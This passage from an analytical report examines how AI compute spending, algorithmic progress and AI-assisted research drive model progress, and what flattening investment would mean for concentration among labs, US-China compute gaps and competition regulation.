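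Anthropic could gain from exaggerating its researchers' skill. But IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that its co-founder Sam McCandlish concluded from the same data that regulation of large developers' models should start at 10^25 operations instead of 10^26, which would burden the company by bringing more Claude models under the rules.

### A worked example

If a lab doubles its spending on compute every year and each dollar buys 25 percent more compute than the year before, the lab's compute grows 2.5-fold a year. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown at the same rate since 2024.

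*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that better methods bring a gain of about sixfold a year, and the example uses that figure. Such estimates rely on outsiders' guesses about training compute. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that those guesses might overstate compute more for recent models than for older ones. If they do, methods have improved by more than sixfold a year.

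Multiplying the three factors gives 2 × 1.25 × 6 = 15, so effective compute grows 15-fold a year. If spending stops growing, the first factor falls to 1 and effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is only 26 percent slower, so the lab would need about 5.4 years to make the progress it would otherwise have made in four.

This result probably understates the importance of money, because the example assumes the sixfold gain would happen regardless of spending. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, many of which need a lot of compute. A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so labs have to test ideas on models of a realistic size.

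Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Progress in methods is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Under this formula, if a lab doubles its researchers but not its compute, the lab speeds up by 46 percent. Nobody has measured the exponents precisely.

The formula extends the worked example. With flat spending, compute grows 1.25-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, which is 24 percent of its former pace on a logarithmic scale. Suppose research labor, including the work that AI does, had been growing as fast as compute and keeps growing at that earlier pace. Research input then grows at 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.24, or 66 percent, of its former pace. If progress in methods slows by the same proportion, the yearly gain falls from sixfold to 6^0.66, or about 3.3-fold. The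 last row of the table instead assumes that progress in methods slows as much as compute growth does.

| Spending on compute | Yearly gain from methods | Yearly growth in effective compute | Growth over four years | Years needed to match four years of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 6-fold | 15-fold | about 51,000-fold | 4 |
| Flat, methods unaffected | 6-fold | 7.5-fold | about 3,200-fold | 5.4 |
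| Flat, methods partly depend on compute | 3.3-fold | 4.1-fold | about 280-fold | 7.7 |
| Flat, methods fully depend on compute | 1.5-fold | 1.9-fold | about 14-fold | 16.4 |

The lower rows overstate the slowdown in the first year or two. A lab with a flat budget still has all the research compute it had before, and its researchers keep making discoveries. Progress slows gradually, as the easy ideas run out and each new one takes more experiments to find.

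### Evidence on how much methods depend on compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue for a link as strict as the one in the last row. Their paper, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes half the time. Time horizons and compute both grew exponentially at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. If labs turn compute into better methods through research, and nothing else speeds up that research, time horizons should grow in proportion to the growth of compute. OpenAI's compute plans imply slower compute growth in later years. Under those plans, they estimate that AI that can do month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests.

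*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take 2.6 more doublings, or less than ten months at that rate. If compute growth fell from 2.5-fold to 1.25-fold a year and time horizons slowed in proportion, each doubling would take about 15 months. Models would then reach month-long tasks in early 2030, about two and a half years later than at the current rate.

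However, the same measurements are evidence against strict proportionality. METR previously estimated a doubling every seven months. Progress has since become nearly twice as fast, while the computing power of newly sold chips has kept growing 2.5-fold a year.

One possible reason is that labs moved compute to where it helped more. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the lab rewards the attempts that succeed. Labs once used very little compute for this. A lab that raises reinforcement learning from 1 to 50 percent of its training compute gets a fiftyfold increase in it without buying more chips, but it can do this only once. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 from about tenfold a year. A doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not begun by November 2026.

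The sixfold estimate itself also has a problem, because some methods work well only with a lot of compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example about "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a model for each piece of text. The design might save 10 percent of the compute in a small training run but make a much larger run four times as efficient. If a lab discovers it and then uses far more compute, crediting the whole fourfold gain to better methods leaves out the spending that made the gain possible.

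Davidson thinks the error is small in practice because labs probably compare models only a few months or a year apart. Suppose a lab trains its 2025 model with 10^25 operations and its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. Suppose also that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model. The measured gain is then 3.3-fold, but it might have been 2.5-fold if the lab had used the 2026 methods with only 10^25 operations. Outside estimates are more prone to this error when they compare models several years apart, because training compute changes more over that time.

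### The acceleration at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on what drives progress inside a lab comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks in the summer and autumn of 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data on models, compute and staff and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this acceleration. They tentatively attribute about 80 percent of it to AI's help with the research.

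The factor of two is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other labs' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the central claim. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The acceleration becomes clear only when the data include models Anthropic uses internally.

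Cotra works out how much faster research must have become. In the worked example, better methods supply about two-thirds of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If overall progress doubles while compute grows as before, methods have to improve about 2.5 times as fast, and Cotra gives a range of two to three. She then assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally, so the speed of discovery rises only with the square root of labor. AI must therefore have multiplied the researchers' labor by four to nine. Cotra raises this to roughly ten because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff estimate that AI multiplies their output by about 12, though people are often poor judges of their own productivity.

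Tadepalli disagrees about the cause. If AI made Anthropic's researchers much more productive, the company would have had a strong reason to give them more compute to test their extra ideas. If labor and research compute rose by the same factor, labor would account for 55 percent of the resulting speed-up, by the exponents above, and 55 percent of METR's 80 percent is 44 percent. Tadepalli likewise concludes that AI's own share is below half.

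This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because a lab can run many more experiments without making its final training runs larger. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure nearly tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, and research used most of its compute in the first half of the year. So Tadepalli's assumption is plausible, although he infers the increase in research compute from Anthropic's incentives. If he is right, a shortage of money would slow progress in methods more than METR's 80 percent suggests.

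Both sides are mostly discussing work whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warns that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much. In METR's newer tests, staff asked models to design evaluations of AI systems and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing which experiments to run takes similar judgment, so AI may speed up a research project's coding long before it can direct the project.

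### Three paths to 2030

Spending affects AI models after a delay. A lab that rents computers already in operation can start new experiments within weeks. A new data center takes two or three years to go from funding to operation, and the lab then needs several months to train and test a model there. The delay for server orders falls between these two. If companies cut spending in 2028, the cut would not affect most models released that year, because labs would have trained them on equipment already bought.

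The next example compares three paths for spending on AI equipment, set at 100 for 2026. On all three, spending doubles every year through 2026, then rises 50 percent in 2027, a rate close to Goldman Sachs' forecast. From 2028 it either grows 40 percent a year, stays flat, or falls by half and stays there. Compute per dollar improves 25 percent a year, and equipment lasts six years.

| Path from 2028 | Spending in 2030 | Installed compute at the end of 2030, compared with the end of 2026 | Delay if methods keep improving sixfold a year | Delay if methods slow in step with compute |
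|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 40% a year | 412 | 13 times | – | – |
| Flattening | 150 | 7 times | 3 to 4 months | about 2 years |
| Contraction | 75 | 5 times | 6 months | about 5 years |

Each delay is how much later a path reaches the effective compute that the growth path reaches at the end of 2030, assuming that labs use a constant share of installed compute. The last column is a pessimistic limit, for the same reason as the last row of the earlier table.

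Even after spending falls by half, installed compute keeps growing about 30 percent a year, because companies add many more chips than they retire and the new chips are faster. Even if equipment lasted only three years, installed compute on the contraction path would be nearly three times its 2026 level by the end of 2030.

If companies bought no equipment after 2027, their purchases from 2025 to 2027 would still give them about twice as much compute in 2030 as they had in 2026. They might also keep equipment longer than planned, since few newer chips would compete with the old ones. A one-gigawatt data center can hold roughly 700,000 H100s, enough for about 20 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations each. Even if investment collapsed, labs could therefore still train models as large as most of those Anthropic released in 2026.

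A lab could still lose access to that compute if it ran out of cash. It would probably protect the compute that serves customers, because customers bring in revenue. Suppose a lab uses a third of its compute for customers and has to cut the total by 30 percent. If it serves customers as before, its research compute falls by 45 percent. But cloud companies with unused data centers would lower their prices, so a lab that still had money could rent more compute with the same budget.

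Larsen and Dean propose that labs limit research on capabilities to 15 percent of their compute from January 2027, compared with 64 percent in their example. By their own rough estimate, this would delay an "intelligence explosion", meaning runaway progress once AI does AI research, by about a year. This cut in research compute would be deeper than the one in the example above, but the delay is short because they expect AI to speed up research a great deal in the meantime. The estimate depends heavily on that expectation.

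### AI researchers and the demand for compute

AI that does research could weaken the link between money and progress. A lab has to pay for each human researcher it adds, but when it improves its models, it gets better AI researchers without raising more money. McCandlish expects that progress may continue to accelerate for this reason, even if training runs do not get much larger.

Davidson describes the condition under which AI progress would speed itself up. In many models of AI research, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Suppose better methods double the amount of research that AI can do. If *r* is above 1, the next doubling of efficiency needs less than twice as much research, so it arrives sooner than the last, and progress accelerates on a fixed set of chips. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, and flat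 spending would eventually slow progress.

The need for experiment compute makes the condition harder to meet. With Greenblatt's exponents and a fixed amount of experiment compute, doubling AI labor raises research input only 1.46-fold, so *r* would have to exceed 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8. Better methods reduce the compute that some experiments need, which makes the condition easier to meet. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks.

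People who think compute will remain the scarce input can cite Anthropic's Kaplan, who calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research even though he thinks algorithmic progress has dominated. The two views are consistent if better methods come from running many experiments. AI systems that do research also need chips, which a lab could otherwise use to run experiments or serve customers. As AI labor gets cheaper, the compute to test its ideas may become the main thing a lab still has to buy.

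Anthropic's budget fits this view, since a company that could improve its models through cleverness alone would have little reason to use most of its compute for research. Its long-term contracts are weaker evidence, because much of that capacity may go to customers. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee as saying that a very large part of the acceleration appears to come from using compute more efficiently. But more efficient training does not by itself reduce the demand for compute, because researchers can use the compute they save to test more ideas.

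Labs could settle part of this disagreement with data they already have. Davidson wants them to publish how well their newest methods perform with the previous year's amount of training compute. If the gain stayed close to the headline figure, progress would depend less on larger training runs. Labs would still need to publish figures for research compute to show how much money it took to find those methods.

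## What spending levels imply for the concentration of AI development

If labs find better methods mainly by running experiments, those that can afford the most compute should pull ahead. Few companies can afford much compute. OpenAI and Anthropic received almost half of the money that private AI companies raised in the first nine months of 2026, and five American companies own about 71 percent of the world's AI compute. If investment flattens, even fewer companies could remain at the frontier, or compute could become cheap enough for new ones to join them.

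### Four measures of concentration

The table gives an earlier and a later figure for each measure.

| Share | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic in worldwide AI funding (CB Insights) | About 30%, first nine months of 2025 | 46%, first nine months of 2026 |
| Rounds with a corporate investor in venture capital | 56%, all industries worldwide, 2025 (KPMG) | 87.9%, US AI companies, mid-2026 (PitchBook) |
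| Five largest owners in world AI compute (Epoch AI) | 63%, early 2024 | 71%, end of 2025 |
| United States in private AI investment (Stanford HAI) | 73%, 2024 | 83%, 2025 |

The second row doesn't show a trend, because its two figures cover different markets.

The labs' share of funding varies widely. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Databricks and the driverless taxi company Waymo received 73 percent of all US venture capital, according to Huxiu. In the third quarter, OpenAI raised about a tenth of CB Insights' worldwide AI total and Anthropic raised nothing. The share will fall in 2027 because Anthropic is now a listed company. Excluding Anthropic would have lowered the 2026 share from 46 percent to 33 percent without making either lab smaller.

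The figure for corporate investors overstates how much money they invest. Google and Amazon led parts of Anthropic's $65 billion round that made up only 23 percent of it, but if PitchBook counts whole rounds, as KPMG does, the corporate total includes all $65 billion. The figure shows how much of the market involves a corporate investor, which is still useful when that investor is also a supplier.

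Computing capacity is harder to measure than spending. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) combines chip makers' sales with estimates of who bought the chips. It puts Google's capacity at the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, a quarter of the world's total. The other shares in the next table are Epoch AI's estimates divided by the same total.

| Owner, end of 2025 | Millions of H100 equivalents | Share of the world's AI compute |
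|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 | 25% |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 13% |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11% |
| Oracle | 1 | 5% |
| All Chinese companies | 1 | 5% |
| Everyone else | about 4.8 | 24% |

Economists often use these shares to measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds the squares of every owner's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000. Google contributes 25², or 625, and the five large owners together contribute about 1,240. The many smaller owners add little. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated, so ownership of compute is only moderately concentrated. Meta had no cloud business when Epoch AI made its estimates, so a lab looking to rent compute had less choice than the table suggests. Excluding Meta raises the index to about 1,400.

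Epoch AI found that the five companies' share rose from 63 to 71 percent in less than two years. These shares are approximate because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to the company that controls them, even if outside investors own part of the data center, and counts some chips before they are installed.

Owning compute is also different from using it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's lab about 1 million and SpaceX's lab 0.62 million. Together, these five frontier labs used about 31 percent of the world's AI compute, though Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. Epoch AI concludes that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier labs. Much of it is used to select advertisements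 and videos or to serve other cloud customers. A new lab could therefore get a lot of compute without taking any from OpenAI or Anthropic, if it could outbid these other users.

### The United States and China

Stanford HAI reports that private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. A gap this wide is new, as American companies have received $757.3 billion since 2013 and Chinese companies $131.8 billion, a ratio of less than 6 to 1. In 2025, investment grew 160 percent in the United States and 32 percent in China.

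Private investment figures understate Chinese spending on AI because much of the money comes from the state and from companies' own funds. State guidance funds invested an estimated $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023. The $184 billion that went to AI firms is more than all the private investment Stanford HAI has recorded in China since 2013. In March 2025 China announced another state fund of $138 billion for AI and other advanced technologies. Large companies such as Huawei and Alibaba pay for AI from their own profits, and the hedge fund High-Flyer financed the frontier lab DeepSeek for years before the lab raised outside money.

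Suppose the state had spread the $184 billion over ten years and spent at the same pace in 2025. Adding $18.4 billion to China's total would cut the ratio to about 9 to 1. That ratio still leaves out company profits in both countries.

Compute gives a better comparison, because it includes chips that companies bought with public money or their own profits. By Epoch AI's count, the five large American owners have about 14 times as much as all Chinese companies combined. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024, which would be at most about half a percent of the world's total.

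American-owned chips are not necessarily in the United States. *What will be the US : China ratio for private investment* (will_aldred and elifland, 2023) asks Metaculus users about the investment ratio. A related forecast beside the question, from about November 2025, was that 64 percent of the world's AI computing power would be in the United States at the start of 2028.

Individual data centers show a similar gap. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, compare one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They estimated the Chinese site's capacity in three steps:

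1. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment, and three of the four seemed to be running.
2. They assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it had been selling four months earlier. That gave 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.
3. A 910C does about 76 percent as much calculation as an H100. The total came to 81,000 H100 equivalents, or 7 percent of Colossus 2.

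Horinger's true capacity could plausibly lie between 36,000 and 141,000 H100 equivalents, or 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2's. The American site has kept growing, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put it at 1.475 million H100 equivalents at the end of November 2026, which lowers Horinger's share to 5.5 percent. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 in early 2028, about a tenth of what Colossus 2 already has.

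More spending would not easily close the gap, because China has plenty of electricity but few advanced chips. Export controls limit what Huawei can make. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates Huawei's output at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's in computing power.

Chinese compute also seems to cost more. Horinger's estimated cost of $6.4 billion works out to $79,000 per H100 equivalent. Carpinelli and colleagues put the cost of a complete installation of a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips at $4.5 million, or about $25,000 per H100 equivalent. The two estimates may not cover the same items, but they suggest that a dollar buys perhaps a third as much compute in China.

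### Why high spending favors the largest developers

A model costs the same to develop whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent about $6 billion on compute for research and training, or 36 percent of revenue. A rival with a tenth of the revenue would have to spend 3.6 times its revenue to do the same amount of research.

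This fixed cost has risen quickly. By 2025 the leading AI supercomputers contained more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and drew as much power as a medium-sized city, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

A company can follow a leading AI lab for less money than the lab itself spends. Leading labs use much of their research compute on experiments, and a company that learns which ones worked can skip many of the failures.

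When chips and power are short, suppliers increasingly want payment in advance, which a start-up still raising its first large round can't offer. Huxiu describes the $3.9 billion round of Crusoe, a data center company, as a way to secure energy, server racks and delivery dates before others do. In Huxiu's data, early-stage companies received only 12.5 percent of venture money.

Long cloud contracts reserve capacity years ahead. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI's contract with Oracle covers 4.5 gigawatts, more than twice the 1.9 gigawatts that all of OpenAI's computers used at the end of 2025. Data center builders can borrow against such contracts, so they tend to build for customers who can promise many years of payments, which a start-up with two years of cash can't do. However, Oracle might never have built those data centers without OpenAI's promise, so the contract doesn't simply take compute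 away from others.

An ownership stake gives a supplier a reason to favor one lab over its rivals. Nvidia took part in about 67 venture deals in 2025, by Huxiu's count, and it could favor the companies it partly owns when chips are scarce. Google has mixed incentives because it supplies Anthropic, owns part of it and competes with it. Anthropic limits its dependence on Google by also renting computing capacity from Amazon and SpaceX.

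Such ties can help newcomers too. In July 2026 the trading firm Jane Street invested in Etched, a start-up that designs AI chips to compete with Nvidia's. Jane Street also became a customer, receiving and testing the chips in August, and then led Etched's next funding round.

### What competition authorities have done

Competition authorities have examined cloud computing, chips and AI partnerships, so far mostly without ruling that anyone broke the law. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission warned in a report that the terms of Microsoft, Amazon and Google's partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic could make it costly for the labs to change suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about the labs. In March 2025, Britain's competition authority decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had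 not gained control of the lab.

The European Union has gone furthest on cloud computing. Its Digital Markets Act puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", companies that other businesses can hardly avoid. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure qualify. Neither met the law's usual thresholds for users and revenue, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). But in June 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that both qualify because they are the two largest cloud providers in the EU.

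The European Commission finalized its designation of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act on December 8 (*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The companies have six months to comply, according to Kirkwood's *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (2026). They must make it easier for customers to move their data and to switch between software services on their clouds. Fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide revenue. The Commission is still investigating whether the law suits cloud computing. Easier switching would help a lab that wants to leave its supplier, but it wouldn't create more chips, and the lab would still owe whatever it had promised under a long contract.

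The French antitrust authority's long investigation of Nvidia was nearly complete in July 2026, according to *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026). *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that the FTC is looking into Arm, which licenses chip designs to other companies while competing with them in data center chips.

The US Department of Justice is asking about Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open models. It is concerned that Nvidia could steer those developers toward its own chips. Nvidia has promised that the site will keep supporting hardware from Nvidia's competitors.

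The Hugging Face deal also exposes a weakness in merger rules. European regulators normally review a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million of revenue in the EU. Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is about $150 million a year, so a deal that affects much of open AI development could escape review. Nvidia has challenged the EU's right to review its earlier purchase of the Israeli company Run:ai, which also fell below the threshold, and Bologa expected a court ruling in December 2026.

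In September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Some reports list this investigation alongside those above, but Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) shows that it concerns danger to consumers. The article does not address whether the labs have too much market power.

### Evidence that rivals can keep up

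The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, even though most come from Chinese labs with far less compute. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes growing use of open models that need little compute and reports that Chinese chips now run popular models and have begun to train some.

A lag of a few months matters more than it used to, however. If the time horizons METR measures keep doubling every 3.6 months, a model six months behind the leaders can handle tasks only about a third as long. Many customers don't need the longest tasks done, so the lag protects what the leaders earn from the hardest work more than what they earn from routine work.

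The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability also falls quickly. At the rates used earlier for improvements in methods and chip prices, it falls 7.5-fold a year, so a $210 million training run would cost $28 million after a year and less than $4 million after two. This assumes that a newcomer knows the better methods, some of which the leading labs keep secret. By the time it catches up with today's models, the leaders will have better ones. Falling costs therefore let many companies match last year's best models, but they don't reduce the cost of matching the current best.

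Investors still back new labs. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI researchers, raised $2 billion in its first round in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, the French lab Mistral raised about $3.5 billion and Safe Superintelligence raised $5 billion. International Business Times reports that companies founded since 2022 received half of all venture money that quarter. But OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so Safe Superintelligence's $5 billion would cover about five weeks of that spending.

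The lead in hardware has also moved between companies. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have each had the world's largest data center at some point since August 2024. SpaceX develops its own models but also rents computing capacity at its Colossus 2 data center to Anthropic, Cursor and the start-up Reflection. As long as owners keep renting to competitors, labs can use giant data centers without owning them.

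### What a flattening would do

One reason to expect consolidation is that a new lab usually has little revenue and depends on its next funding round, while Google can pay its researchers from advertising revenue. If rounds became hard to raise, weaker labs would have to close or sell, and the most likely buyers would be the companies that already own the data centers. Even during the boom, large companies were buying smaller ones or hiring their staff. In 2025 Google paid $2.4 billion to license technology from the coding start-up Windsurf and hired its key staff, and in 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor.

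Competition law would be a weaker obstacle to mergers between AI labs in a downturn. If the five frontier labs in Epoch AI's estimate were the whole market, their shares of compute would give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 2,220. Even a merger of the two smallest would add more than 300 points. American authorities presume harm when a merger adds more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market, but they can allow it if one company would otherwise fail and has no other suitable buyer.

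Cheaper compute could instead make AI development less concentrated. At $3 per chip-hour, $1 billion rents about 38,000 H100s for a year. If a surplus halved the price, the same money would rent 76,000. That is only 4 percent of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025, but it is enough for nine training runs of 10^26 operations, more than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models. Established labs might benefit less from the lower price because their long contracts commit them to pay for capacity whether they use it or not. A newcomer without such contracts could undercut them.

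Ownership of telecommunications networks consolidated after the industry's bust. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002, and Singapore's ST Telemedia took control of Global Crossing, which had reported assets of about $22 billion, for $250 million. In 2005 the telephone company SBC bought AT&T and took its name, while Verizon agreed to buy what remained of WorldCom.

A few newcomers did enter the market cheaply. Cogent, a young internet carrier, bought the main American assets of its bankrupt rival PSINet for about $10 million and sold capacity at low prices. Customers that owned none of the long-distance lines, such as YouTube and Netflix, gained the most from cheap bandwidth.

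AI could follow the same pattern, with fewer owners of data centers and more companies building on them. But chips become obsolete much sooner than fiber-optic lines, so new labs would have only a few years to use the surplus, and they would need investors during that time. The effect on concentration would therefore depend as much on why spending flattened as on how much it did.

| Reason investment flattens | Money for new labs | Price of compute | Likely effect |
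|---|---|---|---|
| Investors withdraw, but customers still want more AI | Scarce | High | Weaker labs close or sell |
| Customers buy less than expected | Scarce | Low | Data center owners merge, and a few labs enter cheaply |
| Supply catches up with demand | Available | Low | More labs enter |
| Large labs list on the stock exchange | Available | Little changed | Little effect on competition |

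Only one of the four would clearly help new frontier labs, so a real downturn seems more likely to lead to consolidation, especially among the specialist cloud companies, which have the most debt and no other business to support them. Companies that use AI rather than develop the most advanced models could probably choose among more suppliers of cheap, slightly older systems.

Consolidation would leave regulators with fewer companies to inspect, and those companies would have more influence over the rules. A government that depended on two or three suppliers would also find it hard to order one of them to stop selling a dangerous model.

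If cheap compute brought in many new labs, no single company would have much power, but regulators could easily miss some of the developers. A law that covers only training runs above a fixed amount of compute would also cover fewer of the capable models each year as methods improved. Most of the new labs would still rent compute from a few data center owners, so regulators could require those owners to report who uses large amounts of it.
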